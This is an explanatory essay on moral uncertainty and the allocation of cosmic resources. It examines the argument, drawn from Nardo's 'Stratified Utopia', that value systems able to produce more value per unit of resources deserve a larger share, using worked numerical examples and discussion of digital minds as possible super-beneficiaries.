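# Whether value systems that can produce more value from resources should receive a larger share of them

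## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

People who think hard about morality often find more than one view plausible, and those views can imply very different uses of the same land, energy or matter. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the ordinary human values of family, friendship, familiar places and a decent life for everyone now living are right. They give the other 50% to the view that the best use of any galaxy is to fill it with as much well-being as physics allows. Now suppose this person, or a society split evenly between the two views, decides what happens to everything humanity could ever reach. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run future, puts that at 20 billion galaxies.

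Equal confidence in two views suggests giving each ten billion galaxies. But under ordinary human values, a second galaxy adds little, let alone a ten-billionth, while under a view that values total well-being, the last galaxy adds as much as the first. That difference alone is a reason to depart from an equal split. A bolder suggestion is that a view that can produce more value from each galaxy deserves a larger share for that reason, even where both views could use the same galaxy.

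### The vocabulary

A *value system*, or theory, is a view about what makes outcomes or acts better or worse. Examples include utilitarianism and the unwritten mix of loyalties and prohibitions that most people live by. A value system cannot own anything, so "giving it resources" means using those resources in the way it ranks highest.

*Credence* is the probability a person assigns to a theory being correct. The person in the example has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories.

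*Moral uncertainty* is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct, as opposed to uncertainty about facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows exactly what the money would do, but she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers, and no further fact about bed nets will settle that.

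*Choiceworthiness* is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given theory. Some theories only rank options. Others also support judgements about how much better one option is than another, and for those theories one can express choiceworthiness as a number.

*Maximising expected choiceworthiness*, or MEC, is the rule that one should choose the option with the highest credence-weighted average choiceworthiness. For an option A and theories T₁, T₂ and so on, the quantity to maximise is

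EC(A) = P(T₁) × c₁(A) + P(T₂) × c₂(A) + …

where P is the credence in a theory and c is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, works through the choice of a lottery winner who wants to give the money away. An impartial theory, with credence 0.4, scores a malaria charity at 1,000 and the winner's family at 10. A family-centred theory, with credence 0.6, scores the charity at 40 and the family at 60. The charity's expected choiceworthiness is 424 and the family's is 40, so MEC favours the charity, although the winner thinks the family-centred theory more likely to be true. The impartial theory prevails because 990 points hang on the choice by its standard and only 20 by the other.

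Defenders of MEC count this as a merit. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the intuition that it is better to run a 51% risk of doing something slightly wrong than a 49% risk of committing an atrocity. Critics call the same feature "swamping", because a theory that a person thinks is almost certainly false can determine the decision if its numbers are large enough. Makins treats the merit and the defect as inseparable, which seems right, and the case for giving productive value systems more resources inherits both. It also inherits the assumption that one theory's 1,000 and another's 60 are on the same scale, which many philosophers dispute.

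### Stratified utopia

The suggestion that more productive value systems should receive a larger share of resources comes from *Stratified Utopia* (Nardo, 2025), an essay posted to the discussion forum LessWrong on 21 October 2025. Nardo starts from the observation that certain properties of human values tend to occur together, and calls the two ends of the resulting spectrum "mundane" and "exotic".

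| | Mundane values | Exotic values |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Human-scale amounts satisfy them | Value grows in proportion to resources, without a ceiling |
| Time | The near future counts for more | All times count equally |
| Material | The actual atoms matter | Only the computation matters, whatever it runs on |
| Causation | Concern stops at what ordinary causes can reach | Concern extends to cooperation with civilisations that no signal from us will ever reach |

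Few people have entirely mundane or entirely exotic values. Nardo's own mundane values include weekend parties, the admiration of peers and raising children, and the exotic ones include maximising total well-being.

Resources also range from proximal to distal. Proximal resources are near Earth in space and time: the solar system, perhaps the local cluster of galaxies, the next million years, and matter one can touch. Distal resources include galaxies billions of light years away, the ages after the last stars burn out, and simulated worlds. *Stratified Utopia* proposes that mundane values get the proximal resources and exotic values the distal ones. The cosmos would then form shells around Earth. In the innermost shell, people still drive cars and hold ordinary jobs, but there is no factory farming or extreme poverty. People further out have very long lives, and beyond them are mechanical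 bodies and virtual worlds. In the outermost shell, matter takes whatever form best serves our idealised values, possibly with no one there to experience anything. Nardo puts the chance of such an outcome at roughly 5%, but the argument about productive values concerns whether it would be desirable, not how likely it is.

Nardo first argues that it is desirable because "the 99/1 split is fair". Exotic values get 99% of the cosmos, which is 99% as good for them as all of it, because their value rises in proportion to resources. Mundane values get 1%, which is also 99% as good for them as all of it, because a small amount nearly satisfies them. Each side therefore gets 99% of the value it could have had, and neither makes an unreasonable sacrifice.

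Dividing the universe works only if neither side minds much what the other does with its part. A commenter on the essay objected that some utopias are net negative by each other's standards. If one person sees wild nature as a pit of suffering and another sees a fully managed environment as a kind of torture, both will be appalled by what the other does. Nardo replied that the compatibility of mundane and exotic values is a contingent fact about the values people actually hold, and offered the Temple Mount in Jerusalem as a harder case, where some would mourn if the Third Temple were never built and others if the Al-Aqsa Mosque made way for it. Nardo thereby concedes that the split doesn't resolve disagreements in general, since it suits only pairs of values concerned with different things.

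### Fractions and absolute amounts

The idea of a lopsided division that satisfies both sides is older than Nardo's essay. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considered turning the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible, but preferred to keep the Milky Way as a preserve for humans and animals. A hundred billion galaxies would remain for pleasure, so the loss would be tiny "in fractional terms". *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) compared three ways to divide resources between humans and hypothetical "super-beneficiaries", beings far more efficient than any human at turning resources into their own well-being: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. By a total utilitarian standard, the third policy is about 99.99% as good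 as the best one. By an ordinary human standard, it may still be more than 90% as good, because the total wealth would be so vast. In August 2025, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* described the same kind of division as a trade in which people with common-sense views get the Milky Way and total utilitarians get every other accessible galaxy. Nardo quotes that passage in a footnote.

All of these proposals measure each side's loss as a fraction of what that side could have had. The mathematician Olle Häggström objected to this in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), written when Bostrom's book came out. He pointed out that the choice of a preserve changes only what happens inside the Milky Way, so the pleasure elsewhere is irrelevant to it. Inside the Milky Way, the choice might be between, say, 10²⁴ beings who thrive and 10⁴⁵ who are happier still. If morality requires maximising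 pleasure, then choosing the preserve is far worse than any other wrong ever done on Earth, and calling the loss a small percentage is like excusing a murder on the ground that seven billion people are still alive. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but he disputes the claim that someone with that preference is still placing great weight on morality.

The fractional measure makes the 99/1 split look fair because it treats the two theories' maxima as equal, setting each at 100%. Someone who thinks the exotic maximum is far more valuable than the mundane one will not accept that assumption.

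### The doubt about range

Nardo raises this worry too in *Stratified Utopia*, but in less detail than Häggström. After making the case for stratified utopia, Nardo lists four intuitions against it. One is that exotic values might have "objectively greater range", meaning that they might be able to create more value. If so, "exotic values might deserve more resources because they can do more with them", even if the two kinds of value start with equal weighting. Nardo gives no example, cites no one, and presents the idea as a doubt about the proposal, not as a position to defend.

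Another item on the list points the other way. Nardo is troubled by a division that gives one value system 99% of the stars, but then partly withdraws the complaint. Nardo argues that theories equating value with something easily measured, such as gold, land or labour, have done worse than theories based on people's preferences, and that a "stellar theory of value" would probably do no better. This is a good reply, but it makes the range doubt harder to state. If a galaxy's worth depends on who is valuing it, then the claim that exotic values "objectively" get more out of galaxies needs a measure independent of both value systems.

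The essay's treatment of moral uncertainty rests on the same point. Nardo argues that both MEC and bargaining between the theories lead to stratified utopia, and a footnote gives a short calculation for bargaining. The MEC argument relies on normalisation, which means rescaling the theories so that some feature, such as the gap between the best and worst options, is equal across them. If exotic values do have the greater range, that rescaling removes a real difference.

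### The argument in four premises

Since Nardo only gestures at an argument, one has to supply the steps. The following version seems the most charitable.

1. The mundane and the exotic theory start with equal weight, for instance because a person has the same credence in each.
2. The value that each theory finds in its preferred use of resources can go on a single scale.
3. On that scale, an extra unit of resource yields more value in exotic use than in mundane use.
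4. Resources should go where they yield the most value.

It follows that exotic values should get a larger share than mundane values, despite the equal start.

The third premise refers to an extra unit of resources, rather than to range as Nardo does, because dividing resources means deciding where the next unit should go. If the premise held for every unit, exotic values should get everything, including Earth, which is a stronger conclusion than Nardo's. A defender who wants to conclude only that they should get "more" must accept that the first units, which keep people alive and their homes standing, yield more value in mundane use.

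Nardo's percentages can be used to calculate when exotic values should get a larger share, assuming the second premise, equal credence in the mundane and exotic theories, and zero value on either theory for having nothing. Let M and E be the value of the whole cosmos by the mundane and the exotic theory. Moving from equal halves to a 99/1 split gains 0.49E and loses at most 0.01M, so it is worthwhile once E is more than about one forty-ninth of M. Handing over the last 1% as well gains 0.01E and loses 0.99M, so it is worthwhile only if E is more than 99 times M. Between those two thresholds, the 99/1 split beats both equal halves and a complete takeover. Taking only part of the last 1% may be worthwhile at a lower E, depending on how steeply mundane value falls as its share shrinks. Exotic values can thus receive a very large majority of the cosmos without being more productive overall, but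 they need the extra productivity to justify taking the rest.

The third premise needs a comparison between the value the exotic theory finds in 10⁴⁵ happy beings and the value the *mundane* theory finds in a living Earth. Häggström's figures don't provide one. They show that 10⁴⁵ happy beings are 10²¹ times as many as 10²⁴, but that ratio compares two uses of the Milky Way by the utilitarian's standard, which favors the utilitarian's preferred use. Forethought's work on value and scale comes closest to arguing for a comparison across theories. It concludes that, on the more plausible ways of comparing them, theories without an upper limit on value should carry more weight than theories with one, at least in choices among futures better than extinction. The same essay calls such comparisons "very thorny" and draws no strong conclusions.

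Even if all four premises hold, they show only where resources do the most good. Nardo's claim that exotic values "deserve" the larger share also implies that a smaller share would be unfair, in that it would wrong someone or at least give someone a legitimate complaint. For example, an executor might have good reason to give an orchard to the cousin who would get the most fruit from it, but the other cousin, who had an equal place in the will, might still fairly ask why skill with apple trees should entitle anyone to the land.

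## What do "more value per unit" and "equal weighting" mean?

The claim that exotic values can do more with resources has at least four readings, and they are easiest to tell apart in an example with numbers. Take 100 units of a single resource, each standing for 1% of everything humanity could ever reach, and suppose that every unit goes either to mundane or to exotic use. If mundane use gets r units, the value of the result on the mundane theory is

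r / (r + 0.1)

and if exotic use gets s units, the value of the result on the exotic theory is

c × s

where c is some positive number. Both formulas assume that whoever manages the resources puts them to the best use by that theory's standard. They also assume that neither theory counts what happens on the other's share, for better or worse.

The mundane function is *saturating*: each extra unit adds less than the one before, and the total approaches a ceiling of 1. It reaches half that ceiling at 0.1 units. The exotic function is *linear*, so each extra unit adds the same amount. The 0.1 is arbitrary, and it means mundane values need a little more than Nardo supposes, since 1% of the resources gets them to 91% of what they could have instead of 99%.

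| Units in that theory's use | Mundane: total value | Mundane: marginal value | Exotic: total value | Exotic: marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | c |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.083 | c | c |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.00098 | 10c | c |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.00001 | 100c | c |

Marginal value here is the rate, per unit of resources, at which value rises at a given level of resources. The mundane rate starts at 10, but the whole first unit adds only 0.909 because the rate falls well before that unit is used up.

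### Four kinds of capacity

This example sets c at 0.005 and assumes for now that the mundane and exotic columns share a scale. *Total* capacity is the value that a theory's best use gets from a given stock. Mundane use has more of it for the full stock of 100 units, which yields 0.999 on the mundane theory and only 0.5 on the exotic one. *Marginal* capacity is the value of the next unit, and which use has more of it depends on the unit. The first unit adds about 180 times as much value in mundane use as in exotic use, but the hundredth adds about 500 times as much in exotic use as in mundane use.

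The *maximum* is the value that a theory could realise with unlimited resources. It is 1 on the mundane theory, and the exotic theory has no maximum. But having no maximum helps only if there are enough resources to exceed the maximums of other theories. With c at 0.005, exotic use would need more than 200 units to exceed the mundane maximum, and humanity has 100.

Lastly, the *unit* of value may be larger. If c rises from 0.005 to 50, the exotic function is still a straight line through zero, but exotic use now yields more value than mundane use from every bit of resources, including the first, because the mundane rate never exceeds 10.

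The argument's third premise is about marginal capacity, the value that each extra unit of resources adds. "Range", the gap between a theory's best and worst outcomes, measures total capacity, and the use with the larger range isn't always the one where an extra unit adds more value. At c = 0.005, the exotic range is half the mundane range, but from the fifth unit on, each extra unit adds more value in exotic use. At c = 0.05, the exotic range is five times the mundane range, but the first unit still adds 18 times as much value in mundane use.

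Philosophers also disagree about how much ceilings matter. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on an online forum, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen asked why anyone should care whether value levels off as resources grow. If it levels off high enough, he argued, some achievable futures could still be many orders of magnitude better than the present. William MacAskill agreed in principle, but replied that people believe in a ceiling because of common-sense intuition, which puts it so low that a flourishing civilisation confined to the solar system would already be more than halfway to it.

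### What fixes the size of c

All of these comparisons depend on c, and neither theory determines it. Within a single theory, saying *how much* better one outcome is than another has a definite meaning, because we can translate it into a preference between gambles. Forethought defines quantities of value this way. A near-best future is more than twice as good as some other future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and extinction is better than getting the other future for certain.

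On the exotic theory, which is linear, one unit for certain is exactly as good as a 1% chance of all 100 units and a 99% chance of none. On the mundane theory, it takes a 91% chance of all 100 to match one certain unit. Both statements hold whatever c is, because multiplying every value on a theory by the same positive number doesn't change the theory's ranking of gambles. A person certain of the exotic theory would therefore act the same whether c was 50 or 0.005. The mundane theory's ceiling of 1 is equally a matter of convention. Only the ratio between the two scales matters, and c expresses it.

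How we compare value across theories can matter a great deal, as *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) shows. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. Halving average wellbeing in order to quadruple the population doubles the sum, so doing it is wrong under average utilitarianism and not doing it is wrong under total utilitarianism. Neither theory gives us a way to determine which wrong is greater.

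Suppose the stakes are equal on total and average utilitarianism in worlds with only one person. In a world of billions, the stakes are then far higher on total utilitarianism, so it determines nearly every practical choice about population, even for someone who thinks average utilitarianism is much more likely to be true. If we instead set the stakes equal in worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism determines nearly all of these choices.

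The same thing happens with the 100 units. If we assume that the mundane and exotic theories agree on the value of having everything, c is about 0.01. If they agree on the value of the first unit, c is about 0.91, and if they agree on the value of the first tiny fraction of a unit, c is 10. Each assumption seems reasonable, but the largest c is about a thousand times the smallest.

### Which theories are linear?

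Forethought sorts moral theories by how the greatest achievable value grows with resources. In "superlinear" theories, value grows faster than resources. Forethought finds these very implausible, though Tyler John, another participant in the symposium, pointed out that they come naturally to anyone who thinks a well-arranged whole is worth more than its parts. In linear theories, value grows in proportion to resources. In other theories, value grows more slowly than resources, either towards a limit ("bounded" theories) or without one, which Forethought considers less plausible. That leaves linear and bounded theories as the serious candidates.

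On linear theories, a tiny chance of a vast civilisation can be better than the certainty of a smaller good one. Imagine a happy, free and peaceful civilisation that never leaves the solar system and lasts until the Sun has exited its red giant phase, in about five billion years. Humanity could affect about 10²² stars, and on a linear theory a civilisation filling all of them could be more than 10²² times as good. A one-in-10²² chance of that civilisation, with near-term extinction otherwise, would then be better than the certainty of the peaceful solar system. MacAskill said in the symposium that this seemed to him the worst problem facing classical utilitarianism. He doesn't think the problem is limited to tiny probabilities, since he also balks at preferring a 10% chance of a civilisation twenty times the size, with a 90% chance of extinction, to the certain outcome. But he also called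 theories on which value diminishes "really problematic", and said he had no positive view he was excited about.

How a bounded theory values extra resources depends on what the bound applies to. Forethought argues that the most natural candidate is the value of the universe as a whole. The universe is probably vast, perhaps infinite, and very likely contains many other civilisations, so anything humanity does changes the total by a tiny amount. If the theory's value function is smooth, it is nearly linear over such a small range.

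Suppose the mundane formula applies to the whole universe, and 100 billion units are already in mundane use elsewhere, a billion times what humanity has. Our 100 units would then move r from 100 billion to 100 billion and 100. Over that range, the value of an extra unit falls by about two parts in a billion, so the theory is practically linear. Each unit adds only about 10⁻²³ to the total, which looks negligible beside any c mentioned so far, but how it really compares depends on how one scales the theories against each other. The argument also depends on the rest of the universe containing a great deal of value, because the curve still bends over our 100 units if humanity is alone.

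Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove related results for theories on which the value of a world is not a simple sum over its inhabitants. They imagine ten billion people, each with a welfare of 1. We can either raise everyone's welfare to 2 or create some number of new people with a welfare of 1.5. On average utilitarianism, raising everyone to 2 is better, however many new people we could create. Now suppose there are also ten trillion people with a welfare of 1 who are unaffected by the choice, and that we could create 100 billion new people. Raising the original ten billion to 2 increases the overall average by about 0.001, while creating the new people increases it by about 0.005, so creating the new people is now better on average utilitarianism.

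In general, as the background population grows, average utilitarianism approaches a theory that adds up how far each new life exceeds the background average. That theory is linear in numbers, but it doesn't always favor adding people, because a life below the background average counts against an outcome. Tarsney and Thomas also find that one theory that gives sharply greater weight to the worse off never approaches a sum of this kind. How large the background population must be for convergence depends on the options being compared.

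MacAskill offered a shorter argument, which doesn't involve aliens, that average utilitarianism can be linear in resources. If a single possible being's wellbeing could grow in proportion to its resources, we could give that being everything. Average wellbeing would then rise linearly with resources, but more slowly than total wellbeing, because the average is the total divided by the number of people who have ever lived.

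The exotic camp is therefore larger than it looks. It includes total utilitarianism, which is linear, and many theories that are bounded or averaging on paper but nearly linear in practice. Mundane values escape the argument only because they are about particular people and places. A parent cares no less about a child when astronomers find more galaxies. In Forethought's terms, a value escapes only if its bound is low and applies to the difference humanity makes. Forethought objects that theories with such a bound violate *stochastic dominance*, meaning that they can favour one option even when another has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of overall goodness and a better chance of reaching some. This is a serious objection to a theory of how good the universe is, but it has much less force against someone who simply loves particular people and places.

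Nardo uses introspection to support the view that mundane values saturate. When Nardo imagines a universe ten times larger, the part of Nardo that enjoys weekend parties "doesn't leap for joy", and it doesn't weep at a universe a tenth of the size. Nardo adds that this may be unreliable, because people think about "the universe" more abstractly than they think about parties. Some mundane values don't saturate, however: someone who wants to be richer than the neighbours wants more whenever the neighbours get more. Nardo replies that status depends on what things cost, and distant stars would be cheap. The two-theory example leaves out status, so its mundane theory is easier to satisfy than many people are.

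### Capacity for disvalue

Under a single theory, the best future may be only moderately good while the worst is dreadful. Tyler John described his own intuitions in roughly this way, saying that maximising pleasure leaves him fairly cold while maximising suffering sounds awful.

Forethought illustrates the point with three versions of utilitarianism: one unbounded, one bounded above and below, and one bounded only above. It sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on all three. The worst feasible future is −1 on the first two versions but −10,000 on the third. The third version therefore has a range of 10,001, compared with 2 for each of the others, and on this scale the whole difference comes from its worst future.

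Range is therefore a poor guide to which theory can produce more value from resources. The extreme case is strict negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering counts. Its range is enormous, so dividing resources in proportion to range would give it a large part of the cosmos. Yet no use of an empty galaxy could be better, by its standard, than leaving the galaxy empty.

A theory like this can still greatly affect what we should do. Forethought describes an ambitious plan with a 70% chance of a near-best future and a 10% chance of dystopia. If we give a third of our credence to each of the three versions, keep Forethought's scale, and treat dystopia as the worst feasible future, the 10% chance of dystopia lowers the plan's expected value by more than 300. On the same scale, even a guaranteed best future would be worth only 1. This is a reason to rule out certain uses of resources, regardless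 of who holds them.

Saturating theories can be just as demanding about avoiding what they consider bad. If the mundane theory in the example subtracted 0.01 for each unit put to a use it considers abhorrent, 99 such units would subtract 0.99, more than the 0.91 it gets from the unit it keeps. Forethought finds the same pattern in bounded theories that total goods and bads separately. Suppose that one flourishing solar system provides more than half of the maximum possible value, and that bads count as heavily as goods. If a civilisation fills all 10²² stars and puts one part in 10²² of its resources to bad use, the bads amount to a whole solar system's worth, which is enough to cancel more than half of the achievable value.

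### Four kinds of equality

In raising the doubt about range, Nardo assumes that the two kinds of value start with equal weighting. Elsewhere, *Stratified Utopia* uses "weight" differently for each way of dividing the cosmos. It means starting wealth in a market, strategic advantage in a war, bargaining power in a negotiation, and, under a single ruler, the priority the ruler gives each value. Under moral uncertainty, "equal weighting" has four plausible meanings, and the strength of the argument from greater capacity varies greatly among them.

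*Equal credence* is the reading most compatible with giving exotic values a larger share. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in each theory can consistently believe that c is large, and MEC will then give exotic values most of the resources, just as the impartial theory prevailed with Makins's lottery winner. This requires no extra principle about what exotic values deserve.

*Equal say* leaves almost no room for the argument from capacity. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define it as the principle that theories with equal credence should, in some sense, have equal influence over decisions, and they try to secure this by rescaling the theories. They distinguish three purposes the rescaling might serve, each of which creates a problem for the argument. First, the rescaled numbers might describe how the theories truly compare. If the rescaling equalises ranges, then exotic values don't have a greater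 range. Second, the rescaling might be a deliberate correction that stops theories with very high stakes from dominating, even if their stakes really are higher. Giving exotic values extra weight for their range would cancel that correction. Third, there might be no true comparison, and the rescaling might only be a workable convention. In that case, there is no objectively greater range to reward.

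We can also equalise features other than range, such as variance, which measures how widely a theory's values spread around their average. Two theories with equal variance may still differ in the gap between their best and worst outcomes. According to Forethought, unbounded theories then place a larger difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future than bounded ones do. The rescaled numbers already include that advantage, so adding weight for it would count it twice.

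A defender of exotic values would do better to reject equal say altogether. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and that if little is at stake according to a theory, we should presumably represent it that way. This position is reasonable, but someone who takes it can no longer present the larger share for exotic values as an adjustment to an arrangement that gave both theories equal influence.

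*Equal bargaining power* treats the theories as if they were parties to a negotiation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a standard rule from bargaining theory, the Nash solution, with credences as the measure of each side's strength. With equal credences, it selects the option with the highest value of

(mundane value − mundane fallback)^0.5 × (exotic value − exotic fallback)^0.5

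where the fallback, or disagreement point, is what each side gets if they fail to agree. Multiply c by four, and the exotic bracket becomes four times as large for every option. Every product then doubles, and the same option still comes out on top. A larger unit of value thus has no effect whatever on the bargain. The shapes of the two functions do affect it, and so does the fallback, since a side that has little to gain from agreement is in a stronger position. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that for moral theories the fallback is hard to identify, because the negotiation is only a metaphor and there may be no fact about what would happen if it broke down.

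*Equal endowments* means giving each theory 50 of the 100 units. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd (2022) develops the proposal that we divide our resources between the theories we find credible and let each theory govern the use of its part. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant observe that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, with shares in proportion to credence. Productivity does not affect the shares.

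The percentage of its potential that each side achieves doesn't depend on c either. In the fractional case for the 99/1 split, moving 40 of the mundane units to exotic values would take from mundane values less than 1% of what they could have had, and would lift exotic values from 50% to 90%, whether c is a thousandth or a million.

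## What reasons are there to think exotic uses of resources produce more?

If the mundane and exotic theories value the same thing, the exchange rate c between them is partly a question of fact. Suppose the mundane theory values the well-being of people now living, the exotic theory values anyone's well-being, and both count a happy year equally. We can then compare how much well-being a unit of resources yields in ordinary human lives with how much it yields in the most efficient use anyone could find.

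In the two-theory example, all but the first few units go to exotic use even when c is only 0.005. Evidence that exotic uses are vastly more efficient therefore matters mainly for the small share that Nardo would reserve for mundane values.

### Nine routes to efficient well-being

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways that digital minds (minds that run on computers) could become super-beneficiaries. Which of these work depends partly on what well-being is. According to *hedonism*, it is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. On *preference-satisfaction* accounts, it is getting what one wants. On *objective list* accounts, it includes goods such as knowledge and friendship, whose value to a person doesn't depend entirely on that person's attitudes.

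| Route | More well-being per unit of resources? | Account of well-being it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | No, only more beings | Any |
| Cost of living | Yes | Almost any |
| Subjective speed | Roughly the same, but one being can absorb far more resources | Any that counts time as the mind experiences it |
| Hedonic skew | Yes | Hedonism, or a list that includes pleasure |
| Hedonic range | Yes, if such pleasures are possible | Hedonism, or a list that includes pleasure |
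| Inexpensive preferences | Yes | Preference satisfaction |
| Preference strength | No answer without a common unit | Preference satisfaction |
| Objective goods and flourishing | More per being, but the cost is unknown | Objective list or flourishing |
| Mind scale | Yes, unless human-sized minds happen to be best | Almost any |

Anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, so digital minds could outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. But David Mathers of the consultancy Arb Research, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* (2022), points out that large numbers are not evidence of efficiency. A billion digital minds that each use as many resources as a human, and live as well as one, produce a billion times the well-being from a billion times the resources. Copying instead supports the claim that the exotic function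 is linear, because it lets total well-being keep rising with resources after a fixed human population can no longer benefit from more. This also assumes that extra lives add value. Forethought notes that a future of happy but very short-lived digital beings might be bad on a critical-level view, which counts only the well-being in a life above some positive threshold.

Speed has a similar effect. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind could live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. But doubling a mind's speed takes close to twice the hardware, so each subjective year takes about as many resources as before, and more near the limits of technology. Speed does let a single mind keep benefiting from extra resources well past the point where a human would stop. This matters to people who think morality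 is about benefiting those who already exist, since the extra years can go to a mind that already exists.

Beings that need fewer resources to live can get more well-being from each unit. Digital minds need no food or housing and suffer no disease or biological ageing. Purely as an illustration, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Mathers objects that they offer little argument and no source for the claim that digital minds will be cheaper to sustain, apart from an allusion to the falling price of hardware. This gap matters because the argument from lower living needs applies on nearly every account of well-being, so much of the case for exotic uses depends on it.

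Mind scale depends on how well-being grows with the size of a mind. Suppose that a mind costing k units has well-being kᵃ, where a is some positive number. A budget of B units pays for B/k such minds, and their total well-being is

B × kᵃ⁻¹

If a is less than 1, the total rises as minds get smaller, so the best use of a galaxy is a vast number of tiny minds, whereas if a is greater than 1, it is a few giant ones. Human-sized minds are best only if the relationship between size and well-being has a kink near our own size. Shulman and Bostrom consider that a suspicious coincidence, though less so on accounts that tie well-being to human nature. They add that much of the human brain seems to contribute little to awareness. For example, a lot of cortex processes detailed vision, yet blind people seem just as aware as anyone else. The argument is persuasive, but it gives no value for a, and a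 value below 1 would suggest that insects may already have more total capacity for welfare than humanity.

### Pleasures, preferences and achievements

Human pleasures fade with repetition. We enjoy food less as our hunger fades, and boredom limits most other pleasures. A designer could leave such limits out of a digital mind, which would then spend more of its time at the top of the human scale, an advantage called *hedonic skew*. *Hedonic range* is the more speculative idea of pleasures beyond anything a human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom argue for it by noting that an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within moments, by staying in a fire, but can't gain nearly as much from a single meal or mating. Natural selection would therefore have favored pains more intense than any pleasure. An engineer would be under no such pressure, and might build minds with pleasures as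 intense as the worst pains.

Mathers doubts both. A mind that never tires of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it, which would be a problem for anybody who thinks a good life needs a balance of different goods, though not for a hedonist. As for range, Mathers suspects that the greatest possible pleasure is equally intense in every conscious mind, because the best way to compare intensities between minds may be to match their extremes. A commenter replied that one person's worst suffering might be 20 times as intense as that person's greatest pleasure, and another's 40 times, in which case we can't match both extremes and the zero point. Mathers agreed that this probably rules out the simple form of the idea. Minds may therefore still differ in hedonic range, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

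Well-being seems to take the fewest resources to produce if it consists in having one's preferences satisfied. A mind could want nothing except that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone presses a certain red button at least once. Almost all the resources needed would go to creating and running the mind itself. Some philosophers exclude preferences that seem unreasonable, such as a wish to count the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Shulman and Bostrom reply that virtual reality could easily supply love, knowledge and achievement to minds that want those instead.

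They are much less confident about *strong* preferences. A digital mind might be indifferent between a guaranteed ordinary human life and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wonderful life, with no life otherwise. Its choices would show that it values the wonderful life 1,000 times as much as the ordinary one. But those choices fit equally well whether we score the wonderful and ordinary lives at 1,000 and 1, which makes the mind a super-beneficiary, or at 1 and 0.001, which means it gets almost nothing out of a life most people would be glad to have. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) raises the same puzzle about a being that desires a wonderful life vastly more than the best human life today.

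We could set the scale by giving every mind's preferences equal influence, but then there could hardly be any super-beneficiaries of this kind. Shulman and Bostrom also object that this method might give a digital thermostat the same weight as a complex mind, and that it ignores the emotion we ordinarily use to judge how much someone wants something. We could instead weight preferences by bargaining power, but that comes close to "might makes right" and gives no guidance to people who want to help the weak. So we can't estimate c from preference strength without a unit that comes from outside the preferences.

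On objective list accounts, digital minds might surpass us in knowledge, sustain more and deeper friendships, and pursue increasingly intricate projects without losing motivation. They could even begin life with perfect moral motivation, whereas every human adult has sometimes lapsed. On a related view, well-being is *flourishing*, or the exercise of a being's characteristic capacities. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to flourish at least as much as humans, but find it less clear what radically superhuman flourishing would be. Mathers asks whether a mind built to maximise one good would have much of the others. Efficiency also depends on the resources used. A friendship ten times as deep as any between humans improves efficiency only if it takes less than ten times the resources, and no one knows how much it would take.

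Shulman and Bostrom argue that with so many routes, at least one is likely to work. This is reasonable, since each main account of well-being has at least one route of its own, and cost of living and mind scale apply to most of them as well. But all the routes require that digital minds have well-being, so they can fail together.

### How much better are the best uses?

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* gives a separate argument, which covers everything a civilisation might do with its resources. It argues that the value produced per unit of resources probably has a *fat-tailed* distribution, in which extreme cases are common enough that a few of them account for much of the total. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations follow this pattern, and the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes seems to as well. On a linear theory, each parcel of resources also contributes separately to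 the total, so some single arrangement of matter must yield the most value for the resources it uses, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. That arrangement might be as large as a planet, or it might be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Given how many arrangements there are, Forethought finds it very plausible that only a small fraction are at least half as efficient as the best one.

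The direct evidence comes from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of bliss his epilepsy brought. Forethought suspects both of exaggeration. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, tried to get numbers from ordinary people. They hypothesize that the most intense human pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest.

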